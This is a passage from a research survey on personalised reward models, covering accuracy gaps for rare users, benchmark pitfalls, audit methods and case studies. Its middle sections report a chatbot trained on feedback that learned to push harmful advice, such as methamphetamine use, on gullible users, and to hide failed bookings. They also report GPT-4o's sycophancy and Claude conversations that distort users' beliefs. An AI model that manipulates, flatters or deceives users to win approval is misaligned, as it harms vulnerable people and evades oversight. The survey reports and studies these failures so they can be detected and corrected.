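*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports a small benefit from personalisation on PRISM. Its method trains the whole network, including the features, and estimates each user's tastes as a range of possibilities, so users with few or contradictory choices get less certain weights. Accuracy was 61.8 percent, compared with 60.1 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. For people with no training data, it was 61.6 percent against 60.2, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.9 points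 over five runs. Three older personalised methods in the same comparison scored between 59.2 and 60.8 percent, so training the features is not enough by itself to produce a clear gain.

The benefit was larger when the simulated users were designed to disagree more. The method of Lee, Kweon and colleagues beat the plain model by 4.9 points on the version of PersonalLLM with the most varied users, and by 1.9 points on the version with the most similar users. The 1.7-point gain on PRISM is close to the smaller of these, but accuracies near 60 percent suggest that much of what determines people's choices there is noise or something the models can't detect.

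Rezk, Pan and colleagues (*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, 2025) found that personalisation made predictions on PRISM less accurate. Their pooled model reached 77.9 percent, while seven personalised ones scored between 52.8 and 74.3 percent. The three papers use different networks and prepare the comparisons differently, so their accuracies are comparable only within each paper. Their results on PRISM range from a loss to a small gain, whereas P-RLHF gained 38 points for the minority on DSP. But the PRISM results are averages over users, and P-RLHF's average gain on DSP was only 5.4 points.

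Errors in preparing the data can produce much larger effects than these. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method, stored preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could tell them apart by punctuation alone. The test set had the same flaw, so accuracy was about 98 percent. It fell to about 59 percent when the researchers corrected the formatting. High accuracy in every group would not have shown that the model had learned users' preferences, because the shortcut worked equally well for everyone.

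### Whether accuracy predicts what users receive

Rezk and colleagues asked whether a more accurate personal reward model leads to better personalised text. They used reward-guided decoding, in which a language model picks each next token (a word or part of a word) based on the token's log-probability plus a multiple of the user's reward. They considered best-of-N sampling too slow for this purpose.

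They first measured policy accuracy, which is how often the combined score still ranked a user's preferred response above the rejected one. On a dataset of summaries with two simple styles, the ranking of methods by reward accuracy was only weakly related to their ranking by policy accuracy. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.31 with the smallest language model and below 0.1 with the two larger ones. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.08 means the method with the better reward accuracy also had the better policy accuracy in 54 percent of pairs of methods. On PRISM, τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.29.

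A method that trains a small separate network for each user had a reward accuracy of 76.8 percent but a policy accuracy of only 50 to 55 percent, depending on the size of the language model. Without any reward, the language models scored between 62 and 65 percent, so adding the reward lowered policy accuracy. LoRe had a reward accuracy of 82.6 percent and a policy accuracy of about 81 percent. One plausible reason for such differences is that reward models learn from complete responses, while this kind of decoding requires them to score unfinished ones.

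Ranking two existing responses correctly is a different task from writing a good one. To measure the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues built the Pref-LaMP dataset from researchers' abstracts and titles. For each abstract, the preferred response is the researcher's own title and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. In an early version, language models wrote the rejected titles, but a simple classifier could recognise them by traces the models left, much like the punctuation in the LoRe data.

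Each system then wrote a title for every abstract, and the researchers measured how closely it matched the real one. Methods whose reward accuracy differed by 20 points produced titles that matched almost equally well. When the language model had 7 billion parameters, showing it relevant examples of the user's past preferences beat the best reward-based method by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words. This measure is crude, since a user might have liked a title that shared few words with the real one.

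These results come from one way of using a reward, with small reward models of 0.5 billion parameters or less, so they don't show that accuracy never matters. Lee, Kweon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling instead and found that their more accurate reward model also selected better responses for people it had not been trained on. *RewardBench 2* likewise linked accuracy to success in best-of-N sampling. A reward model's accuracy can therefore be informative about one use and misleading about another, even on average. None of these correlations shows whether a gap in accuracy between two groups leads to a similar gap in the quality of the responses they receive.

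People also find personalised responses hard to judge. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between trained reward models and human ratings of such responses. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the shortfall comes from uncertainty in the ratings. An annotator who has to guess what another user would like judges less accurately than that user would, particularly if the user's needs are unusual.

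### Scores by type of task

Benchmarks for reward models usually divide their test cases into categories, so one can compare a model's average score with its score in its worst category. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether reward models adapt to what a request calls for. They had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, varying qualities such as formality, conciseness and technicality. For each response, they then wrote a request that only that response suits. For example, a short, formal answer to a question about armed robbery is matched with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual answer with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

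A reward model needs no information about the user here, because the request itself shows what she wants. The best-scoring model in the published comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked 70.0 percent of pairs correctly on average and 65.9 percent in its worst category, reasoning. The gap grew when the model had to pick the right response out of all four, a task where guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. It then averaged 49.2 percent overall and scored 42.0 percent on reasoning.

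Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report larger gaps for single-score reward models in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They trained the final layer of two models on 550,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, an older general benchmark, and on RPR, which is divided by kind of preference, such as humour or scientific rigour.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Average | Worst category |
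|---|---|---|---|
| RMGAP, pairs | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 65.9% (reasoning) |
| RMGAP, best of four | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 42.0% (reasoning) |
| RewardBench | Gemma-2B | 73.3% | 46.7% (difficult chat) |
| RewardBench | Llama3-8B | 86.2% | 68.4% (difficult chat) |
| RPR | Gemma-2B | 71.4% | 50.6% (user-friendliness) |
| RPR | Llama3-8B | 85.3% | 71.9% (user-friendliness) |

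The larger model does better in its worst categories, but the gap between average and worst-category accuracy remains 13 to 18 points. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), however, which tests whether reward models can judge responses for particular users, the 7-billion-parameter version of the InternLM2 reward model beats the 20-billion-parameter version in all three domains. The smaller version scores between 66.0 and 75.0 percent, and even the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scores below 76 percent in every domain.

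The reward model with the higher average accuracy can be the worse choice for a particular task. In Zhou and Li's pairwise results, a Llama-based Skywork model averages 68.0 percent and a Qwen2.5-7B model used as a verifier averages 66.8 percent. On reasoning, however, the Qwen model scores 65.7 percent and the Skywork model 63.8 percent. A developer whose users mostly ask for help with mathematics and code would do better with the Qwen model, despite its lower average.

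Scores below 50 percent need more careful interpretation here than in the DSP results. Zhou and Li count a tie as a mistake, so a model that often gives two responses the same score can fall below 50 percent without preferring the wrong responses. This may explain why another Qwen2.5-7B setup, which rates each response separately, gets only 33.0 percent of writing pairs right. The low score on RewardBench's difficult chat category has a different explanation. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) notes that the benchmark includes adversarial examples, which are pairs chosen because they tend to mislead a judge.

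The number of responses per case also affects comparisons between benchmarks. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases in six subsets covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties subset, each case has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing would score 25 percent, compared with 50 percent on the original RewardBench, which has two responses per prompt. *RewardBench 2* reports that models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original, and part of this drop may come from the extra bad responses in each case.

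None of these categories is a rare task like the knitting example. Reasoning and writing are common uses of language models, and a category's share of a benchmark reflects the designers' choices, not how often people make such requests. Within a category as broad as writing, a reward model could be much less accurate on a small family of requests than it is on average. Zhou and Li removed all non-English prompts, and Eldagla and colleagues kept only English comparisons, so their evidence excludes users of less common languages.

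### Low accuracy and undetermined weights

A reward model can score low on one group or category even when training has determined all its weights. Conflicting tastes produced the gap on DSP, and ties or deliberately misleading pairs can produce others. Inconsistent labels also lower accuracy, even for a reward model that has learned everyone's true tastes.

Sometimes the training data contain enough comparisons to determine a weight, but they push it in the wrong direction for the group in question. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment in which further training on a narrow set of harmful advice made a Llama-based reward model favour harmful advice in other domains too. Two versions of the model preferred the harmful response in 86 to 97 percent of held-out pairs. Their overall scores fell by less than 5.5 points and were still higher than that of an unmodified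 Qwen-based reward model. A benchmark average would therefore have hidden an almost complete reversal in one category.

Luo and colleagues provide evidence about the low scores on user-friendliness using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the two responses in a training pair differ most. The strength of each direction is essentially its directional coverage. They then used each of the 100 strongest directions by itself as a reward model. On user-friendliness, the best direction got 79.8 percent right, compared with 50.6 percent for the trained Gemma-2B model.

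Some of this improvement is luck, because the best of 100 directions was picked using the test data. The category has a little over 80 test pairs, and the best of 100 independent random guessers would get about 64 percent of them right. The chosen direction's 79.8 percent is well above that, so the model's features probably contain information about user-friendliness that the trained score does not use.

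One of the two directions that reached 79.8 percent is the tenth strongest out of 2,048. The training pairs therefore differ much more along it than along most others, so poor coverage is an unlikely explanation for the low score. More plausibly, user-friendly responses weren't consistently labeled as better, or the labels were based on other qualities that conflicted with user-friendliness.

Weights can also be poorly determined where no gap in accuracy is visible. Eldagla and colleagues randomly split 941 people from Community Alignment into two halves and fitted the shared direction to each half separately. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did, with 67.0 percent accuracy against 67.2. The scores from the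 two directions had a correlation of 0.92.

Quite different weights thus gave nearly the same results on ordinary comparisons, as expected if the data constrain some directions much more than others. When the researchers instead refitted the model to the same people from ten random starting points, the weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9999. Retraining on the same data would therefore have made the weights look far more certain than they were.

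The directions fitted to the two halves could still rank responses differently when those responses differ in ways that are rare in the dataset. Eldagla and colleagues did not test this, but they applied the direction fitted to PRISM to Community Alignment. It got 59.8 percent of comparisons right, compared with 63.6 percent for the original reward model and 70.5 percent for the direction fitted to Community Alignment itself. Some of this drop could come from weights that PRISM left undetermined, or from real differences between the people and prompts in the two datasets.

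## Rare users when systems are optimised on feedback

A reward model's accuracy on a preference dataset does not show what a language model will write once developers train it to earn high rewards. Some developers also train on ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. These ratings cost little to collect and come from the people the system serves. But a language model often has information about its user, so it can learn to win approval from different users in different ways.

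### A vulnerable 2 percent

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a few users reward harmful advice. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, to act as a therapy chatbot. Each simulated user had one of twelve problems, such as gambling, smoking or violence. The model received a profile of the user and a message, then wrote one reply. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, instructed to take the user's perspective, rated the reply from 1 to 10.

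The researchers created two kinds of user. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habit. The other users, whose profiles described them as independent, did not rate such replies highly.

In each round of training, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single responses marked good or bad and doesn't need paired responses. They used the ratings directly as the reward, so they didn't have to fit a reward model to them.

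The experiments included populations with 2, 10, 50 and 100 percent gameable users. Even at 2 percent, the model learned to encourage the gameable users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one matched pair of conversations, from a model trained with 10 percent gameable users, a man three days off methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would help him get through his shifts. The model urged him to take it when his profile described him as too dependent on the chatbot, but suggested other ways of managing stress when his profile described him as open to them.

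The other 98 percent of users don't prevent this, because the model can learn to treat the two groups differently. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 2.88 points, while encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.06. That gain is tiny, but training moves the model towards it once the model can tell the two groups apart.

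Training on the extremes may also give a small group disproportionate influence. If the researchers selected from all users together, and every gameable conversation ranked in the top sixteenth, the 2 percent would supply 32 percent of the positive examples. This figure is an upper limit calculated from the training settings, not a measured share.

The model could also learn to target gameable users without a profile that called them gullible. In follow-up experiments with different clues, half of the users were gameable. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original profiles. When both groups opened with identical messages and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others. Imperfect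 targeting therefore also harmed users who had never rewarded the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. The model can still learn tricks that work on the average annotator.

### What the tests detected

The researchers ran three standard tests on the trained models. Two measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One checked whether a user's stated guess changed the model's answer to a quiz question, and the other checked whether the model judged an argument, poem or solution more favourably when the user claimed to like it. The third test measured how often the model completed sentences in a toxic way.

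Training often left these scores unchanged even when all users had been gameable. With 2 percent gameable users, the therapy model's scores no longer differed from the original model's. This is expected if the model misbehaves only when its input contains signs of a gameable user, which the test prompts lack. The harmful behaviour did carry over to new topics within the same kind of conversation, and sometimes to other kinds.

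Two attempts at prevention also had limited success. In one, the researchers mixed general safety comparisons into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the comparisons made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the model had become safer.

Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it changed the form of the deception in one setting, where the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Instead of claiming that the booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. One version of the filter used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do, but it was not clearly better than the others.

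Williams and colleagues did not test their systems on real users, and they describe parts of their settings as unrealistic. Their experiments show that targeting can emerge but don't measure how often it does. Harmful behaviour also emerged when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't specific to one small model.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small number of malicious ratings from ordinary users can make a model repeat false information to everyone. The knitting example suggests that this may happen because a few labels can determine a direction's weight when hardly anyone else supplies evidence about it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies people in the United States, Britain and India who discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how people's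 beliefs and decisions change. The study adds human evidence about manipulation, which had been lacking, but does not examine what training on users' ratings produces.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A related failure occurred in a deployed system after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

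The update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

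Adding a new signal can reverse a weight even when there is no lack of data and both signals are perfectly precise. Suppose the primary signal gives agreeableness a weight of −1 and the users' ratings give it +2. If the ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the combined weight is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, and training discourages agreeable replies. If they make up two fifths, the weight is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2, and training encourages them.

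Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small number of people and compares the results. None of the evaluations used to approve the release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

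The A/B test shared a weakness with the training signal, as a held-out set drawn from the training data does. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn approval could do well on the test by flattering people. Giving the update to more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the replies they approved of were good for them.

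OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It planned to let interested users test models early and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI observed the test results and the model's behaviour after release, but its explanation of the cause is an inference. Neither account compares groups of users or reports a training run that left out only the thumbs signal, which would have isolated its effect. The update seems to have made replies more flattering for people in general, so the error wasn't confined to a rare group. The risk probably varied much more between users, because agreeing with someone's delusion can do far more damage than praising a poem too much. OpenAI mentions risks involving mental health, emotional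 over-reliance and risky behaviour.

### A small percentage of a very large number

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of users show signs of serious distress each week. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* pairs these estimates with the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed. The table multiplies each estimated share by that number of users.

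| Possible signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users by June 2026. At the same rates, the first row would be more than 630,000 people, but the rates may have changed.

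OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure. Suppose 0.05 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 80 percent of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 percent of everyone else, it flags 0.07 percent of users, and about 43 percent of those are false alarms. The estimates also describe people in distress rather than bad replies, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress.

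Even a complete failure for such a group could go undetected in an A/B test. In a test with 100,000 users on each version, about 70 users of the new version would show signs of psychosis or mania. If all 70 changed from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would fall by 0.07 percentage points, while the standard error of the difference between the versions would be up to 0.22 points.

Tests on difficult conversations gave much clearer results. In more than 1,000 mental-health conversations, an earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27 percent of cases and an updated version in 92 percent, according to an automated evaluation. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the earlier version would have done much better on typical ones. OpenAI estimated that, in recent real use, the update had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies in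 difficult mental-health conversations by 65 percent.

These results show that the earlier model did badly on a rare kind of conversation. OpenAI doesn't say whether the cause was a wrong weight in a reward model. Clinicians helped with the update by writing ideal responses and rating the model's replies, which gave OpenAI a different kind of evidence from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The clinicians themselves disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time. OpenAI also changed the product, for example by sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so we can't tell from the improvement in real use what the new training data contributed.

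Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026 that links long ChatGPT conversations in the previous year to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. The report associates GPT-4o with several cases of serious harm, and OpenAI has since retired the model. These links don't establish that a chatbot caused any of the deaths, let alone that a particular error in its reward did.

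### Approval of harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rate conversations that may harm them. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's view of reality or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations.

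The risk depended strongly on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind. For software development, which made up about 40 percent of use, the figure was below 1 percent. Conversations about code therefore weigh heavily in the overall rate.

The researchers also examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate collection of over 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have actually adopted a false belief. However, approval was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values on the model's advice, often because they regretted doing so. Users can therefore give good ratings to conversations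 that harmed them if they haven't noticed the harm.

This evidence is observational. Users choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. The pattern held within every topic the researchers examined, so people's greater enthusiasm for some topics can't fully explain it.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful replies of these kinds, generated 32 replies to each, and used best-of-N sampling to choose among them. Selecting more strongly for a high score did not change the share of harmful replies much. The reward model therefore didn't favour these replies, as users' raw ratings appeared to, but using it didn't protect users from them either.

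This result could come from a weight near zero on the relevant direction, from a reward model that prefers harmful replies on some prompts and harmless ones on others, or from one whose scores depend mostly on other qualities. An average over 360 prompts can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### A quirk from one personality setting

A less serious case from 2026 began with a setting that only some users chose. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1's release. This apparently didn't concern OpenAI much. By March, with GPT-5.4, references to goblins and similar creatures had increased further, and another analysis found them especially common for users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality.

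In the explanation that traeai reposted, OpenAI says it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures while training the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that the company retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it used these words more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

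The word counts and the concentration among Nerdy users are observations. OpenAI inferred from them, and from what it knew about the training, that the reward caused the habit and that the habit then spread to other settings. Williams and colleagues' chatbot mostly confined its harmful behaviour to the users who rewarded it, whereas this habit reached people who had never chosen the Nerdy setting. Even then, an occasional mention of a goblin would hardly change an overall measure of quality, but comparing the settings showed where to look for the cause.

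### Harmful feedback or missing data

These cases may arise because the training data leaves a weight undetermined, which better-chosen comparisons could correct. Alternatively, the feedback may reward the wrong thing, in which case more feedback of the same kind would not help.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues fits the second explanation by design. Gameable users reliably rewarded harmful replies, so adding more of them would have strengthened the harmful behaviour. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o also fits it, as do the high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found. Their reward-model test is more ambiguous, because either an undetermined weight or conflicting feedback could make a reward model indifferent on average.

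Missing data may still have weakened the safeguards. In the therapy experiment, the general safety comparisons probably contained few signs of a gameable user, so they did little to train the model to behave well towards such users. One test would be to train on comparisons written for these users' profiles and judged by someone who can recognise the harm. The version of the filter that turned harmful conversations into negative examples was close to this test, but its judge missed the subtler cases.

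The choice between the explanations also depends on what counts as a user's true reward. If her true reward is the rating she gives at the time, a gameable user who approves of harmful advice has no regret in the technical sense. If it is what she would endorse a month later, her rating is a biased label. Users who regretted following Claude's advice gave lower ratings, which suggests that later feedback would contain information that immediate approval lacks, though it would still miss people who never realise they hold a false belief.

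None of these public cases includes a measurement of the latent direction. The goblin case comes closest, since OpenAI traced the behaviour to a particular reward signal, but creature words are a visible property of the text and don't show which direction in a reward model's features raised the score, or how much the training comparisons varied along it. To show that an unidentified direction caused a failure, a developer would need to locate that direction, measure how well the training comparisons covered it, and check that other weights fit the training data equally well but rank a different response first for the affected users. Outsiders can't do this without the reward model and its training data. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the wider lack of knowledge about chatbots and mental health on the companies' deliberate opacity.

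## Methods for finding the gaps

An auditor who suspects that a reward model serves a particular group badly can collect cases from that group and measure the model's accuracy on them. If she has no particular group in mind, she has to look for one by searching the model's features, its errors or the responses it scores highest. Every such search needs some evidence of the problem, such as an unusual pair or a wrong prediction, and rare groups provide little of it.

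### Testing a known group

If a group makes up a share p of use, a random sample of n cases misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 0.1 percent of use, a sample needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of including even one from the group, and one case is far too few to estimate accuracy. Estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385 cases from the group. The 0.25 assumes an accuracy of 50 percent, which requires the most cases. If the true accuracy is 90 percent, 139 cases are enough.

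| Group's share of use | Random sample with a 95% chance of at least one member | Random sample that yields 385 members on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3,850 |
| 1% | 299 | 38,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 385,000 |

Stratified testing fixes the number of cases from each group in advance. At 385 cases per group, twenty groups need 7,700 in total, however small the groups are. Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of use gives an overall figure. Most of the effort goes into finding the cases, and more cases are needed if a few people supply them all. If ten knitters provide all 385 judgements for their group, and the model's successes on one knitter's pairs have a correlation of 0.1, the judgements carry about as much information as 81 independent ones.

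Benchmarks often leave out the groups that most need testing. When Luo and colleagues tested their models on RPR, they kept five categories with more than 80 cases each and dropped the others for lack of data. Even with 80 cases, the margin of error is about 11 points.

Reward models need separate tests for different tasks as much as for different users. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. On 512 varied prompts, the model favoured only bold text out of seven kinds of formatting. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. An auditor who used only the varied prompts would have missed this preference for lists.

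### Spectral audits

A spectral audit looks for directions that the training comparisons barely cover. It needs neither labels nor a list of groups. The auditor runs both responses of every training pair through the reward model and subtracts one response's features from the other's to get a difference z. She then averages z zᵀ over all pairs to get a matrix Σ. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀΣv is the average squared difference along v, and multiplying it by the number of pairs gives the directional coverage of v.

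The eigenvectors of Σ with the smallest eigenvalues are the directions along which the pairs differ least. To find out what such a direction means, the auditor can look for new responses that differ strongly along it and read them.

Suppose that in the recipe example, where detail and allergen warnings always increase together, every difference is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Then Σ has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction (1, −1), which means more detail and fewer warnings. Checking the features one at a time would miss this gap, because both vary in every pair.

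For a new pair with difference z, the auditor can calculate

h(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z.

Statisticians use the term leverage for this quantity divided by the number of training pairs. In the knitting example, 9,990 pairs differ by one unit of clarity and ten by one unit of stitch-count quality, so Σ = diag(0.999, 0.001). A new pair scores about 1 if it differs by one unit of clarity and 1,000 if it differs by one unit of stitch-count quality. An auditor can compare these scores with the average over the training pairs, which always equals the number of features, here 2. The standard error of the weight on stitch counts is the square root of 1,000 / (10,000 × 0.197), or 0.71.

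If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, Σ has no inverse. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue fixes this, but the size of the constant then determines how high the uncovered pairs score. The auditor should therefore treat those scores as a warning, not a measurement.

Eigenvalues can mislead her because they depend on the units of the features. Multiplying the stitch-count feature by 100 raises its eigenvalue from 0.001 to 10 without adding any information, whereas h(z) stays at 1,000. Subtracting the average difference first is also a mistake, although principal component analysis usually does it and the derivation by Luo and colleagues assumes it. If every winner is one unit clearer than the loser, winner minus loser is always (1, 0), and subtracting the average leaves nothing. Putting the two responses of each pair in random order avoids this problem.

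Luo and colleagues decomposed the differences in 550,000 pairs this way, but to find the strongest directions, not the weakest. They examined the top 100 of 2,048 or 4,096 and left open whether the last 100 contain noise or something meaningful. When they combined directions to suit a kind of preference, using more than 100 brought no further gain. They tested this on benchmark categories large enough to measure, so the result gives little reason to ignore weak directions that matter to a rare group. The combinations for ordinary chat relied mainly on the first few directions, while those for reasoning gave more weight to directions throughout the top 50. Luo and colleagues did not calculate h(z), so their results don't show whether high scores predict errors.

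A weak direction may be harmless if the responses that users choose between never differ along it. The auditor can check this by computing a second matrix, Σ_new, from responses the language model now writes, and then the ratio of vᵀΣ_new v to vᵀΣv for each direction v. The largest ratio resembles the coverage number of Kim and colleagues. She should do this separately for each kind of request, because averaging over all requests would hide variation that occurs only in rare ones.

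The audit also can't detect labels that push a well-covered weight the wrong way. The direction that best predicted user-friendliness for Luo and colleagues' smaller model was the tenth strongest, so a spectral audit would have passed it.

### Kang's diversity diagnostic

Σ contains no information about who judged the pairs. If many pairs differ in a sesame warning but nobody who labelled them has an allergy, the warning direction still has a large eigenvalue. Kang uses a diagnostic that does take account of users,

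tr(Σ_λ H),

where Σ_λ is the covariance of the user heads, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To build H, Kang takes the 10 percent of user–request combinations in which the best response leads the second best by the least. For each, Δφ is the difference in features between those two responses, and H is the average of Δφ Δφᵀ. The diagnostic is large when users disagree about properties that separate close contenders.

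Calculating it requires the true user heads, and the true rewards to identify the two best responses. A simulation provides both, but a developer has only estimates, often from very little data. Lee, Kweon and colleagues note that users in PRISM have 5.7 conversations on average. Errors in the estimated heads can be mistaken for differences between users, especially along poorly covered directions. Suppose all users have the same true weight on direction 2, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.71. The estimated weights will then have a variance of about 0.5, even though the true variance is zero. A strong penalty on personal deviations instead makes real differences look smaller.

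Even with perfect knowledge of the heads, the trace can hide a gap. Let Σ_λ = diag(10, 0), and let H be the identity matrix, so that both directions matter equally for close decisions. Then

tr(Σ_λ H) = 10 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 10.

Users vary widely along direction 1 and not at all along direction 2. If they all give direction 2 zero weight, their choices contain no information about it. Yet the diagnostic is the same as for Σ_λ = diag(5, 5), where users vary widely along both directions.

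The diagnostic can also be zero when nothing is wrong, because Σ_λ measures variation around the average head. If all users give clarity a weight of 1, the variation along clarity is zero, but their choices still reveal how clear they find a response. Kang's sufficient condition instead uses the second-moment matrix G, which does not subtract the average.

Kang's simulation illustrates the difference. It has ten users and ten latent dimensions. Subtracting the average from ten heads leaves at most nine independent directions, so Σ_λ must be zero along at least one direction, even though the diagnostic was 17.46. Such a zero does no harm if G has full rank, but you can't tell from the trace whether there is a zero or whether it matters.

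A better check replaces Σ_λ with G and lists the eigenvalues of GH instead of adding them up. With G = diag(10, 0) and the same H, the eigenvalues are 10 and 0, and the zero shows the gap. A zero can also come from H, when close contenders never differ along some direction, so the auditor has to look at H as well. This check still depends on good estimates of the heads.

### Clustering the errors

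Slice discovery starts from the model's mistakes. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as using a validation set to find rules that pick out subpopulations on which a fixed model does badly. It requires validation data because large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few informative errors there.

To apply this to a reward model, an auditor would run it on held-out comparisons, mark those it gets wrong, and cluster them by their features. She would read each cluster, guess what its members share, and test the guess on new cases.

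Suppose a reward model gets 90 percent of 10,000 held-out pairs right. Ten of the pairs are about knitting, and it gets five of those wrong. If knitting were no harder than anything else, the chance of five or more errors would be only 0.16 percent. But an algorithm that examines 1,000 clusters of ten pairs would find, on average, one or two such clusters by chance. With noisy labels and an overall accuracy of 70 percent, any given cluster would have a 15 percent chance of five or more errors, even if it were no harder than the rest.

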